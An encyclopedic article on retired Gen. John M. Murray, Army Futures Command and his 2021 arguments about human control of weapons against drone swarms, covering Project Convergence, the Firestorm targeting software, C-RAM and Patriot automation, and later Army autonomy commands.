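# General John M. Murray on AI-speed warfare and human control of weapons

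## Murray, Army Futures Command and the Army's turn to AI

John M. "Mike" Murray is a retired US Army general and the first commander of Army Futures Command, the headquarters that ran the Army's modernization from 2018 to 2025. Writers on artificial intelligence and war cite his views on human control of weapons. In 2021 he argued that humans may be unable to keep up with a swarm of drones attacking together, so a weapon might have to fire at incoming machines without a person approving each shot. He also held that a human must be involved in any decision with a lethal effect on a person.

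### Career

Murray became an infantry officer in 1982, after Ohio State University. Thompson (2021), in *Gen. Murray, commanding general of AFC, retires after nearly 40 years*, lists his commands, which began with a company in the 4th Infantry Division (Mechanized). He later led a battalion in Germany, and then the 3rd Brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division during the Iraq war. In Afghanistan he commanded Joint Task Force-3 and Bagram Airfield and served as a deputy commander of US forces. He also commanded the 3rd Infantry Division, which an official biography, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lieutenant General John M. Murray* (2017), places at Fort Stewart, Georgia.

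Murray came to AI after commanding infantry and spending three years working out what equipment the Army would pay for. Immediately before Futures Command, he was the Army's deputy chief of staff, G-8, the Pentagon officer who builds the service's funding program. He had held that job since August 2015, according to Inside Defense's *Murray nominated Army futures commander*, which adds that his selection for the new command surprised some observers.

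Murray received his fourth star and took over Futures Command in August 2018. His retirement ceremony took place on 3 December 2021, after nearly 39 years as an officer.

### What the command was for

The Army founded Futures Command because it was unhappy with how it had been getting new equipment. Murray described the old pattern in a May 2021 interview that Army Times carried. One group would write a requirement, the document that states what a new weapon must do, and throw it "over the wall" to another group that had to buy the weapon. Ten years later everyone would complain about what arrived, because nobody had considered at the start whether the technology was ready or a factory could make the weapon.

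The remedy was to put requirements writers, engineers and scientists under one four-star general. According to ExecutiveGov's *Lt. Gen. John Murray confirmed as first Army Futures Command chief*, Bruce Jette, then the Army's acquisition chief, said Murray would oversee the Army laboratories that had previously answered to Jette. Eight cross-functional teams worked on the Army's top priorities, including long-range missiles, combat vehicles, helicopters, and air and missile defense. Murray paired the teams with the program managers who would eventually buy the equipment, and he had soldiers test early prototypes before anyone wrote a final requirement.

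The limits of Murray's authority were disputed throughout his tenure. The acquisition branch kept its legal powers over purchasing, but Ryan McCarthy, as he was leaving office as Army Secretary, signed a memo that in some cases shifted authority from that branch to Murray. When asked in the interview whether the memo still stood, Murray said he had not heard either way. He thought working relationships mattered more than "a piece of paper".

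The command's output is hard to judge from the Army's own accounts. Thompson (2021), in *Army thanks inaugural Army Futures Command leaders for exceptional service*, reports that 24 of the Army's 35 signature modernization efforts would be in soldiers' hands by fiscal year 2023, but that count includes prototypes. Murray also set up a software factory that trains soldiers to write code, a laboratory for working with small companies, and an Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. He began Project Convergence, a yearly series of experiments that use AI to help link sensors, commanders and weapons.

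The Defense Department set the rules on autonomy in weapons in its Directive 3000.09. Murray could choose which prototypes soldiers tested and press for a requirement, but his role gave him no say over when a weapon may fire on its own. His remarks on drone swarms were an informed commander's argument about what future weapons would need, and did not state or change US policy.

### The Army AI Task Force

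On 2 October 2018, Mark Esper, then Secretary of the Army, issued a directive to set up an Army AI Task Force. It was to work closely with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Defense Department had set up four months earlier. Brig. Gen. Matthew Easley became director of the task force, which came under Futures Command, then less than six weeks old.

Murray's part began after that. At a conference in Detroit in November, he announced that the task force would operate mainly from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center in Pittsburgh. Breaking Defense's *Army AI Task Force Comes To Pittsburgh, c/o CMU* quotes his remarks at length and gives the fullest account of what he expected the group to do. It would find the machine-learning work already under way in the Army, devise a framework for small projects that could later grow or merge, and build a testbed.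 It would also review Army policies that might hinder machine learning and automation, and plan how to hire and keep people with the right skills, which he thought was perhaps the most important job of all. He also told the audience that many of the military AI tools then exciting uniformed leaders were new uses of technology that private citizens had owned for a decade.

The Army formally activated its AI Task Force in Pittsburgh on 1 February 2019. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Hosts Activation of U.S. Army AI Task Force* (2019), Esper called the activation a critical step in modernizing the force. Murray praised the ingenuity on college campuses and described his command's job as setting direction, matching money to priorities and holding people accountable. Neither is quoted on autonomous weapons or ethics. The university listed the task force's initial priorities as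 equipment maintenance and logistics, situational awareness, and humanitarian and disaster relief.

It was very small. Easley told Breaking Defense that he expected fewer than 20 people, about two-thirds of them in uniform. By March 2019 he had half of the roughly 16 people planned (Kimmons, 2019, *Army leaders discuss benefits, challenges with AI systems*). That October, five Army officers and two Army civilians worked in the Pittsburgh office, alongside five university staff who were there to bring in other campuses and companies.

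The first projects dealt mostly with personnel and maintenance. One pilot used personnel data to help officials who decide on security clearances spot risks sooner. *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward* (Sheftick, 2019) describes another that would warn helicopter crews when their aircraft needed maintenance. A third, a talent-management program, would suggest job assignments for officers. Its developer, Maj. Kevin Goulding, insisted that it would not replace the managers who make those assignments.

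One early project relevant to weapons was an algorithm the task force was testing to search imagery for military objects such as an adversary's tanks. The software only identified objects, but any weapon that chooses its own targets has to begin with the same step. Easley told Kimmons that people want a clean answer, but the system may be only 80 percent confident of what it has found. If that figure is accurate, one identification in five is wrong. An enemy could also plant false information to fool the software. Easley's solution was to train operators to understand what the results mean, which assumes they have time to think about them.

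The task force gave ethics some attention. In 2019, Col. David Barnes, who taught philosophy at West Point, was studying the ethical issues AI raises while at the task force on what its deputy director called a "sort of sabbatical."

### In, on and out of the loop

Arguments about human control of weapons rely on three phrases, which an air-defense gun can illustrate. Suppose the gun guards an airfield, and a radar and a computer aim it. The radar picks up a small drone three kilometers away, flying at 30 meters per second, so the crew has about 100 seconds before it arrives.

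With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each engagement before the gun can fire. The computer tracks the drone and points the barrel, but the gun fires only after an operator studies the screen and presses a button. If the operator is unsure or busy with something else, the gun does not fire and the drone gets through.

With a *human on the loop*, the gun engages by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The screen shows that the gun will fire in ten seconds, and an operator who recognizes the drone as friendly presses a stop button. Inattention now has the opposite result, because the gun fires unless somebody presses the button.

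With a *human out of the loop* (some speakers say "off the loop"), the gun selects and engages targets, and no one can intervene in time. The crew may have switched it on an hour ago and gone to a shelter. Or an operator may be sitting there with a working stop button, but the gun fires half a second after the radar finds something, before anyone could read the display.

That last case shows that the border between being *on* the loop and *out* of it depends on time. A stop button keeps a person on the loop only while the warning lasts longer than the person needs to understand it. A supervisor with 100 seconds to assess one drone has plenty of time. If 40 drones arrive together, the same 100 seconds allow only 2.5 seconds for each, and the supervisor may be out of the loop even though the gun's settings haven't changed.

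Under Murray's two-part view, the crew could let the gun fire without approving each shot if the radar had found a drone, but a person would have to take part in the decision if it had found a helicopter with a pilot inside. Someone or something must first tell the drone from the helicopter, and Easley's software might be 80 percent sure of that kind of identification.

### What became of the command

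The Army deactivated Army Futures Command on 2 October 2025, less than four years after Murray left. It merged the command with Training and Doctrine Command, which Breaking Defense (2025) reported was also closing, to form a new four-star headquarters called Transformation and Training Command.

In February 2026 the Army activated Futures and Concepts Command, a three-star headquarters that took over much of Murray's old work. It has more than 25,000 people and is responsible for concepts, experiments, requirements and research. Borgeson (2026), in *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM*, describes it as one of three major commands under the new four-star headquarters.

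The command was called Futures and Concepts Command for eight months. On 1 October 2026 Adam Telle, the acting Army Secretary, signed a memo ordering the creation of a command for autonomous systems, and on 13 October Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, announced that Futures and Concepts Command would become that command. Reports disagree about the new name. The headline of Myers (2026) is *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*, but *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) gives the memo's term as Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, or FASCOM. *LaNeve to industry* (Sampson, 2026) reports the same name from LaNeve's speech, so FASCOM is the better name to use.

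LaNeve told the command to start with autonomous units at the level of the corps, a formation of several divisions. The units listed in *Three-star will head Army’s new autonomy command* (Lawrence, 2026) include those for autonomous fires (artillery and missiles), watercraft, armored reconnaissance, breaching obstacles, and helicopters that fly alongside drones. Telle's memo also addressed the purchasing question that had repeatedly troubled Murray. It called for a single acquisition executive for autonomy (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*) and left the choice of office to the Army's acquisition chief.

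Telle was following an announcement by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who on 30 September 2026 unveiled an Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole US military. Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. Myers describes the Army's renamed headquarters as the Army component of the new command, which does not yet exist. A new combatant command needs legislation, and as of early December 2026 an interim team, Project Agincourt, was still doing the preparatory work.

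Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a Pentagon memo of 30 November sets out the timetable. The team is to confer with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and have a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. It aims for an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass a law, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has, according to the memo.

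## Murray's case for letting weapons fire at drones without approval of each shot

Murray made his case about drone swarms at two online events, more than five years before the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. He spoke in January 2021 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and in April at a conference on the law of war. He phrased much of his argument as questions.

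### The January and April remarks

The January event was an hour-long conversation about Army modernization. CSIS's *Project Convergence and Army Modernization* (2021) and the Army's own account, Olderog's *AFC highlights Project Convergence, latest initiatives* (2021), both date it to 25 January. The journalist Kris Osborn dates it to 26 January, a mistake that may have arisen because the Army published Olderog's article that day.

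In *Autonomous Weapons May Fire Without Humans .. But Only on Defense*, Osborn quotes Murray as saying that a human might have to make "that first decision" when defending against a drone swarm, but that he was "just not sure that any human can keep up" with one. Murray then asked how much human involvement is needed for "non-lethal decisions". By non-lethal he seems to have meant that nobody is aboard the target, though the weapon could still be a gun whose shells could land on somebody. Osborn goes on to imagine a computer that would confirm a whole swarm was unmanned and attack it within milliseconds, but Murray proposed no such system.

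In a separate interview in Osborn's *A Debate's Brewing Over Allowing AI To Destroy Drone Swarms*, Murray was more specific about what he might hand over to a machine. He asked whether it could make the "initial decision" about which effectors (weapons such as guns, missiles or jammers that stop drones) to use against a swarm, and in what order. This fits the January remark if a person first decides to fight the swarm and the machine then decides how. But Murray didn't say so, and "initial decision" could also mean that the machine decides before a person does.

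Futures Command held the conference on 22 April with the Lieber Institute, West Point's center for the law of war, and Murray gave the opening remarks. The institute's *The Future Character of War and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) connects the event to a wargame earlier that year about fighting in 2035.

Murray asked his audience to picture 100 drones, "some lethal, some sensing, some jamming, some in command and control". He asked whether a human could pick out which ones to engage first and then "make 100 individual engagement decisions", and whether a human in the loop was even necessary when the target was a machine. He said that with the swarm three kilometers away, "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard".

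Asia Times, which quotes these remarks at length, wrote in its reporter's own words that the rules on human control of AI "might need to be relaxed". Murray made a narrower claim. He called the matter "open for debate" and, in a remark Inside Defense also quotes, spoke of "nuanced cases" in which humans can't keep up.

Murray's argument has two parts. A swarm arrives too fast for a person to judge each drone. That judgment is also unnecessary, because the targets are machines and the Army already owns defenses that can fire automatically at incoming objects. Murray needs both parts because speed alone would equally justify firing automatically at a mass of crewed aircraft, which he did not want.

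### One operator and 100 drones

Murray gave a distance and a number of drones but no speed. The table shows how many operators it would take to give each of his 100 drones five or ten seconds of attention at three assumed speeds, using the arithmetic from the earlier airfield example.

| Drone speed | Time to cover 3 km | One operator's time per drone | Operators needed at 5 seconds per drone | Operators needed at 10 seconds per drone |
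|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 100 seconds | 1 second | 5 | 10 |
| 50 m/s (180 km/h) | 60 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 9 | 17 |
| 100 m/s (360 km/h) | 30 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 17 | 34 |

The bottom row is the speed that Murray's "30 seconds" implies if he meant the time until the drones arrive. He may have been speaking loosely. Slower drones could also leave less than 30 seconds for thinking, because detecting the swarm and shooting at it take up some of the flight time.

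Even the top row is a best case for the operator, because it assumes that the work starts the moment the drones are three kilometers away and that the last shot can wait until the last drone is overhead. If the defenders want every drone down at least a kilometer short of the base, they lose a third of the time, and the operator has about 0.67 seconds for each. That is enough time to press a button for each of the 100 drones, but not to examine each radar track.

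So one person can't meaningfully approve every shot, but may well be able to approve a single decision to engage the whole swarm, because the full 100 seconds, or even 30, would be available for that judgment. This is close to Murray's "first decision" in January. An operator could instead approve the swarm in ten groups of ten, with ten seconds for each group at the lowest speed in the table and three seconds at the highest.

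How much control a single approval gives depends on what it covers. If the operator approves the 100 tracks on the screen, the weapon needs new permission to fire at a helicopter that appears a moment later. If the operator instead approves firing into a block of sky for the next two minutes, the weapon could fire at the helicopter as soon as it flies in.

### Could several operators share the work?

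An obvious reply to Murray is to use more operators. If the 100 drones fly at 30 meters per second, five operators could give each drone five seconds, and the Army could surely find five operators for an important base. Murray's arithmetic therefore shows that one person couldn't approve every shot against a slow swarm of that size, but it doesn't rule out a team doing so.

The reply gets weaker as the swarm grows. Col. Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, told reporters to expect hundreds of drones and potentially thousands. If an operator took five seconds to approve each shot, a thousand drones flying at 30 meters per second would require 50 operators. An attacker can probably add drones more easily than a defender can add trained crews.

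Operators can divide up the work of setting priorities less easily than the work of approving shots. Murray asked which drones a human should engage *first*, and answering that requires comparing all of them. Five operators who each watch a fifth of the sky might all choose sensibly and still leave the most dangerous drone until late because it is in the busiest sector. Software could rank the drones and assign them to operators, who would keep a veto, but the software would then set the order of fire, which is part of what Murray was asking to hand over to machines.

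Earlier detection would also help. For one operator to spend five seconds on each of 100 drones, the radar would have to detect them 500 seconds away, or 15 kilometers at the lowest speed. But Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* describes the swarm in Murray's scenario as flying low and jamming American sensors to avoid detection until the last moment.

The arithmetic also depends on the human being the slowest part of the defense. Suppose a base has one gun that needs five seconds to destroy a drone, so it can stop only 20 drones in 100 seconds. An operator could check the next target while the gun fires at the current one, so removing the operator would save almost no time. Murray's point is more convincing for a base with many guns, missiles or jammers that can work at once.

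### C-RAM and Patriot

Murray cited precedent for his claim that approval of each shot may be unnecessary. "In many ways we do this already," he said in April, naming two Army systems, C-RAM and Patriot.

C-RAM (Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar) protects bases from shells and rockets. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* traces it to a 2004 request from Gen. Peter Schoomaker, then Army chief of staff, for a better defense of troops in Iraq. Radars detect an incoming round and work out where it came from. The system turns on strobe lights to warn people to take cover, and it authorizes a land-based version of the Navy's Phalanx gun to fire explosive bullets at the round. Murray said C-RAM "engages off a radar hit". If it detects a conflict in its radar image, presumably something like a friendly aircraft, it shuts down and re-engages when the conflict is gone.

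The crews did more than this suggests. *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors* (Brabenec, 2009) describes soldiers in an operations cell who watched the airspace and approved fire. Sailors at the gun then made a last check that the target was not a coalition aircraft. By the definitions set out earlier, these soldiers and sailors were in the loop.

The C-RAM gun doesn't need a person to approve its fire. *Last line of defense*, from its manufacturer RTX, lists search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the gun's functions, and Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025) notes that the Navy's version fires without human permission. Navy ships usually have open water around them, so a stray burst is less likely to hit a bystander. C-RAM therefore shows that a gun can pick out and shoot an incoming object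 by itself, but it is weaker evidence that the Army had grown used to letting one do so over land. A caption in Asia Times credits the land-based gun with more than 375 intercepts and no friendly or collateral losses, but if Brabenec's account is typical, people were approving the fire.

Patriot, the Army's main air and missile defense system, is a better example of the control Murray had in mind. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, explains its two modes. In both, the radar detects and classifies an object, and the crew can add information from other sources. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize an engagement before the system fires. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

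Murray pointed out that taking Patriot off automatic is "a human decision", but people make that decision once, for the mode as a whole, and may make it long before any particular shot. Hawley complains that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence the system. Patriot's engagement logic came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system the United States built for the first salvo of a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. They turned to it in the 1991 Gulf War because engaging Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles was too quick and complicated for a person to handle step by step.

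Hawley's account supports Murray on speed. Hawley thinks operators who approve each shot, or even supervise too closely, could be overwhelmed in a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, so the defense has to be close to autonomous. But his early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, because the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. A drone swarm resembles a missile salvo in its numbers, but it flies lower and slower, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. Patriot is therefore a better precedent for Murray's point about time than for trusting a machine to identify targets.

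The Pentagon's advisers had also wanted to change that precedent. After Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in 2003, the Defense Science Board urged a move toward a "man-in-the-loop" approach (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). Ten years later, according to *Patriot Wars*, the Air Force still held authority for every Patriot shot.

In ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021), Pelini says that the military did not "have the authority to have a human out of the loop" against drones in early 2021. He and Murray can both be right about the rules, despite seeming to contradict each other, if a supervisor with a stop button counts as part of the decision. Hawley is skeptical of counting supervisors this way. For years the Pentagon had required "positive human control" of automated air defenses without clearly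 defining it, and in Hawley's experience people thought the requirement was met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Supervisors' attention fades during long, quiet watches, and a supervisor who has lost track of the situation can't intervene usefully when a swarm appears.

By August 2025, Lt. Gen. Sean Gainey, head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, was asking for more than Murray had. He told a conference that future defenses should be reliable enough to destroy drones and missiles without involving a human. The system would have to tell threats apart, identify them positively and select the right interceptor. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," Gainey said. But according to Defense One, he thought it more important to bring more sensors, intelligence and people to the job.

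### Lawyers at the mapboard

The mapboard in Murray's April remarks came from his experience in Afghanistan, where, he said, officers made life-and-death decisions almost every day around a map or a digital display. The operations, intelligence and fires officers were there, along with the staff judge advocate, the command's lawyer. "The lawyer always got a say," Murray recalled. The lawyer's questions included whether a proposed strike was a legal response under the law of armed conflict, and the discussion usually took some time. Murray expected such discussions to become "few and far between", and *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority*, from the Association of the United States Army, quotes him as adding "if existent at all".

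If an operator has one second for each drone, a lawyer has no time to advise on each shot, so legal advice would have to go into rules set beforehand. Lawyers and commanders would need to agree on what kinds of object the weapon may fire at and where, how long it may stay switched on, and what must make it stop. Murray did not work this out in public, but it follows from what he said. C-RAM's pause is already a small rule of this kind, because somebody had to decide ahead of time that a conflict on the radar should stop the gun from firing.

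A lawyer at the mapboard can ask about a fact that nobody foresaw, such as a column of refugees that arrived overnight beneath the expected line of fire. That check is lost when a rule replaces the lawyer's review, because a rule covers only what its writers thought of and what the sensors can detect.

Enemies can also study a rule and exploit it. An attacker who knew which signatures an automatic defense ignores would have good reason to copy them. Rob Lawless, a West Point professor, asked the April conference about the legal limits on disguise. *Army commanders must navigate changing rules of war on future complex battlefields* (Army Times, 2021) gives the example of a Stryker armored vehicle emitting a signature like a city bus's.

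Rules set beforehand also change how a court would judge a commander. The legal test is whether the commander acted reasonably, and Sasha Radin of the Lieber Institute wondered what "reasonable" would mean in 2035, when so much would depend on data that might be biased, corrupted or hacked. With an automatic defense, a court would focus largely on the decision to switch it on and what the commander knew then about its faults. Lt. Col. Keith Donnell, who led the Army's future studies branch, thought commanders would need legal experts with them to identify risks and offer options. If Murray was right about the pace of fighting, most of that help would have to come during planning.

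Murray offered no solution, and Breaking Defense's reporter heard none from the speakers who followed. The Army and West Point kept working on the problem in a joint study that had begun in fall 2020. Lieber Institute's *The Law and Character of War in 2035* (2022) describes the study and a different worry it raised, that some ideas in the law of war might themselves "exact high operational costs". Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025) reports that at a third annual symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts were still discussing how the law affects the development and use of future systems.

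### The line at lethal effects on people

Murray limited his argument to attacks on machines. He said in April that for a lethal effect on another human, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". He believed this was well within existing policy. In the interview with Osborn, he had also called decisions about human life "clearly in the human domain".

Under Murray's wording, a person can be "in that decision-making process" without approving each shot, for instance by ordering an attack that a machine then carries out. His own example involved stricter control. At Project Convergence in 2020, a person approved each computer-generated order before it went to the guns. He did not present human control as permanent, though he expected AI to serve human decision-makers "for the near term and probably far into the future" where a decision would take a life.

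Murray wanted lawmakers to take up the question rather than have the Army settle it by itself. He said the Army was "bound by policy that's established by our lawmakers", who represent the people. "Now is the time to have that debate", he said, because he wanted it to happen before the Army needed an answer in combat.

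## Murray's case for AI that advises while a human fires

When an attack might kill people, Murray wanted a human to make the decision and AI to speed up the work leading to it. At an Army experiment in Arizona in September 2020, he described this as "keeping humans in the loop and allowing them to do what they do best" (Schauer (2020), in *The most important thing the Army is doing*). The experiment was his main evidence that this partnership could be fast. For evidence of accuracy, he relied on a comparison between algorithms and young tank gunners.

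### Decision dominance

The Army called its goal decision dominance. In *Q&A*, a March 2021 interview with Freedberg and Hitchens, Murray explained the term as a commander's ability to make "a good decision, not a perfect decision, faster than their opponent". He thought the Army's planning process was long and laborious. Commanders always have imperfect information, so waiting longer would never lead to a perfect decision.

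When the interviewers asked whether the Army was too focused on finding things to shoot, Murray replied that linking sensors to weapons was "only a very small part of decision dominance". A commander might also want to know whether the enemy will go left or right, which targets the enemy tends to attack first, or what the public is feeling and how to exploit it.

"Good, not perfect" is a sensible standard for many of those questions. A commander who guesses wrong about left or right can correct the mistake with troops kept in reserve. The standard is harder to accept for the small part of decision dominance that involves firing, because a shell that lands on the wrong people can't be taken back. Murray also spoke of making "a better decision faster", which requires more than speed, since a commander could decide sooner than an opponent and still decide worse. The Army's first big experiment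 dealt with firing, and the result the Army publicized was about speed.

### Project Convergence 2020

The Army held the first Project Convergence at Yuma Proving Ground, a desert test range in Arizona, in August and September 2020. *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (Lacdan, 2020) describes a five-week exercise with more than 800 soldiers and civilians, while Schauer counts six weeks and more than 900 people. The exercise cost $23 million, according to Freedberg, about as much as one rotation at a Combat Training Center, where Army units practice large battles. Murray thought the Army ran about 22 of those rotations a year.

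Murray wanted the Army to test technologies before setting requirements. The Army had done the reverse with Future Combat Systems, a canceled program that relied on inventions arriving on the Army's schedule. Murray called relying on that "always a bad bet". At Yuma, the Army tested about 30 technologies for cutting the time between seeing a target and shooting at it.

Programmers worked beside the soldiers and changed the software as problems appeared. Murray and Lt. Col. Richard Hagner, who served on his staff, write in *Project Convergence* (2021) that the programmers revised code nightly, and that the same work would have taken months of back and forth between laboratories. At first, a Marine Corps F-35B fighter could not communicate with the ground troops, but by the end it was finding targets for ground weapons and attacking targets that ground observers had found.

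### One fire mission

Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* and Fox News describe what appears to be the same mission at Yuma, an attack on enemy rocket launchers. First, a helicopter standing in for a future scout aircraft worked with small drones that flew ahead, found the launchers and sent their location back through a network of data links.

The location went to Firestorm, the software that Murray described as the "brain" connecting sensors to weapons, according to Defense News' *Army conducting digital Louisiana Maneuvers in Arizona desert* (2020). Firestorm mapped the battlefield, worked out how urgent the target was, compared the available weapons, and checked the airspace for conflicts with friendly aircraft. It then recommended a prototype long-range howitzer as the shooter.

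A person had to approve the match before the order went to the gun. The National Interest's *The U.S. Army’s Project Convergence 2020 Is the Future of War* reports that the software paired sensors with shooters in seconds and that the pairing was "still approved by a human". The howitzer then fired a guided shell 56 kilometers and destroyed the launchers.

Other missions began with satellite images. A program called Prometheus searched them for threats and produced coordinates for the weapons. An Army official told Breaking Defense that analysts in the United States would have needed "hours and hours" to do the same work.

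The Army chose not to let its Firestorm software fire weapons. Firestorm was already aiming some vehicles' weapons, and a Breaking Defense reporter suggested to Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who led the exercise, that it might be able to fire them too. "That is nowhere on the scope," Coffman said. But by the time a person became involved, the computers had already ranked the target and picked the gun. Coffman told C4ISRNET that this pairing of targets with weapons happened "faster than any human could execute" (*The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence*, 2020), so an approver who wanted to redo Firestorm's work would have lost much of the speed.

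### What the 30 seconds measured

Murray and Hagner report that a traditional call for fire takes 10 to 20 minutes and that Firestorm did it in under 30 seconds, which is at least 20 to 40 times faster. Murray had earlier told Breaking Defense of "some success" in going from satellite to shots fired in less than 20 seconds.

Neither figure is an average. Murray and Hagner don't give the number of missions they timed, how much the times varied, or exactly when the clock started and stopped. On the longest shots, the clock must have stopped before impact, because a shell that covered 56 kilometers in 30 seconds would average almost 1,900 meters per second, roughly twice the speed of a howitzer shell leaving the barrel. Lt. Gen. James Richardson, who became acting commander when Murray retired, later gave an average of 14 minutes for soldiers at the National Training Center, but he counted until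 the rounds hit the target. Some of the gain may therefore come from stopping the clock earlier. Even with two or three minutes added for the shell's flight, the Yuma mission would be several times faster than Richardson's average.

Lacdan reports that the demonstrations did not hit all their targets, and Janes describes "a series of misfires" that made people wonder whether the network the Army had built specially for the event was to blame. Coffman said the Army had pushed the network to its limits and learned it would not be good enough on a larger scale.

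Yuma was a proof of concept that showed the steps could work in sequence. Murray and Hagner judge that Firestorm moved from level 3 to level 6 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technical readiness. Level 6 means that a prototype has been tried in realistic conditions. They do not report how it performed against jamming or decoys, or how often it proposed the wrong target.

Their article also doesn't report how long the human approver looked, what was on the screen, or how many recommendations the approver refused. If someone approved every recommendation, the software may have been right each time, or the person may have stopped checking. The Army could find out which by slipping a few known wrong targets into the list and counting how many the approver caught.

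### Results from 2021 onward

The 2021 experiment was much larger, with more than 110 technologies and seven kinds of mission. Richardson and two colleagues presented its results in CSIS's *Project Convergence*. Richardson said the Army had cut the 14 minutes to "seconds", but gave no exact figure. In Defense One (2021), Gen. James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, credited faster movement of data with improving "decision dominance", a phrase he used more narrowly than Murray did.

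This time the Army tested the effects of interference. Each kind of mission ran for about a week, and on Fridays the organizers degraded the network. They denied troops GPS, satellite communications and line-of-sight radio at different times. Richardson said the interference "did have an effect" and that the 2022 experiment would go further.

The network had trouble even without an enemy. On some days, automatic reports of units' own positions used 96 percent of its capacity. Col. Toby Magsig, who directed the exercise, wanted that capacity for the pictures that commanders need before they approve a lethal attack. A commander who doesn't receive the picture has to refuse, wait, or trust the software.

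The software also made mistakes. Gary Lambert, the lead analyst, said soldiers were recoding algorithms in the field after a "false classification of a target", but did not say how often such errors occurred. Magsig said the services had no standard message for reporting that a target had been destroyed, so an algorithm could waste ammunition on wreckage.

Later experiments brought in more allies and newer equipment. NTSA's *Army Experiment Brings Military Closer to Joint All-Domain Command Control Goal* describes a two-phase event in March and April 2025 with forces from six other countries. In July 2026 the 4th Infantry Division tested a new command network at Fort Irwin, California. Army officials told Defense Daily that it had brought successes and "some challenges", and that they were preparing to issue the network more widely.

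In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Defense Department had no framework for tracking progress toward its joint command-and-control goals, and that people had limited awareness of the lessons of earlier experiments. All three of GAO's recommendations were still open in July 2026. The next month, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) called for better schedule and cost information on the Army's new battlefield networks. These findings are about management, and there appears to be no public audit of how often Firestorm was right or how well people checked it.

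### "Develop the loop"

Murray and Hagner wrote that the debate over humans in the loop and on the loop was important, but "we first need to prove that we can develop the loop". They meant that the Army had to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons before it could usefully decide where to put a person.

There is a good practical case for this order of work. The F-35B example shows how basic the problems were, and Magsig's team found more than 20 message formats in use across the services. In one test, a green box on a Navy display became a red box on an Army one. Requiring human approval does little good if the approver can't trust the colors on the map. The Army also had to learn how long the other steps took before it could work out how much time it could give a person.

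The case against it is that engineers make choices that affect the human's role while they build the connections. They decide which data reaches the approver, how much network capacity to reserve for it, and whether the screen shows one recommended target or several with reasons. To a team trying to cut the time from minutes to seconds, a careful approver looks like a delay. Changing a system later is also expensive, as the Army knew from its own equipment. Richardson said it would cost too much to fix every old system that used the wrong message format, so the services would have to rely on translators.

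The second case is stronger for a system that may kill people. The Army did not have to settle the policy debate before it connected its radios, but it could have tested the approver in the same five weeks. That would have followed Murray's own advice to experiment before writing requirements. Magsig's later wording suggests the question was still unsettled. He said that a human had to be "on the loop", which does not require a human decision before each shot, but in the next sentence he said that lethal force needed a human decision-maker.

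### The 80 percent gunner and the 98.8 percent algorithm

At the April 2021 law-of-war conference, Murray also argued that AI could make soldiers' decisions more accurate. During the Cold War, he said, tank gunners trained on flash cards of NATO and Warsaw Pact equipment, and the Army considered them ready for battle when they could tell friend from foe 80 percent of the time. According to Breaking Defense, he said algorithms on experimental platforms "can get to about 98.8 percent accuracy."

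Murray did not describe a test that both the gunner and the algorithm took, so his figures don't establish that the algorithm would make about 17 times fewer mistakes (1.2 in 100, against the gunner's 20). His 80 percent was a pass mark, so many gunners may have done better. His 98.8 percent was what an algorithm "can get to", which sounds like a good result rather than a typical one. He didn't mention what input the algorithm was given, or whether the vehicles were moving, camouflaged or half hidden by smoke.

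A small error rate can also produce many false alarms. Suppose a sensor sees 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are enemy tanks, and the algorithm correctly classifies 98.8 percent of the tanks and 98.8 percent of the other vehicles. It will flag nearly all 20 tanks, along with about 12 vehicles that are not tanks, so more than a third of its targets will be wrong.

Murray's safeguard was the gunner. "That algorithm just makes a recommendation," he said, and the trigger pull was "up to that kid behind the cannon". His two percentages can be used to estimate how much the gunner might help, if the gunner and the algorithm make their mistakes independently and are each as accurate about friends as about enemies. Out of 1,000 friendly vehicles, the algorithm alone would call 12 enemy. A gunner who fires only after agreeing with the algorithm would fire on two or three of them, but would also reject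 a fifth of the real enemies that the algorithm had correctly identified.

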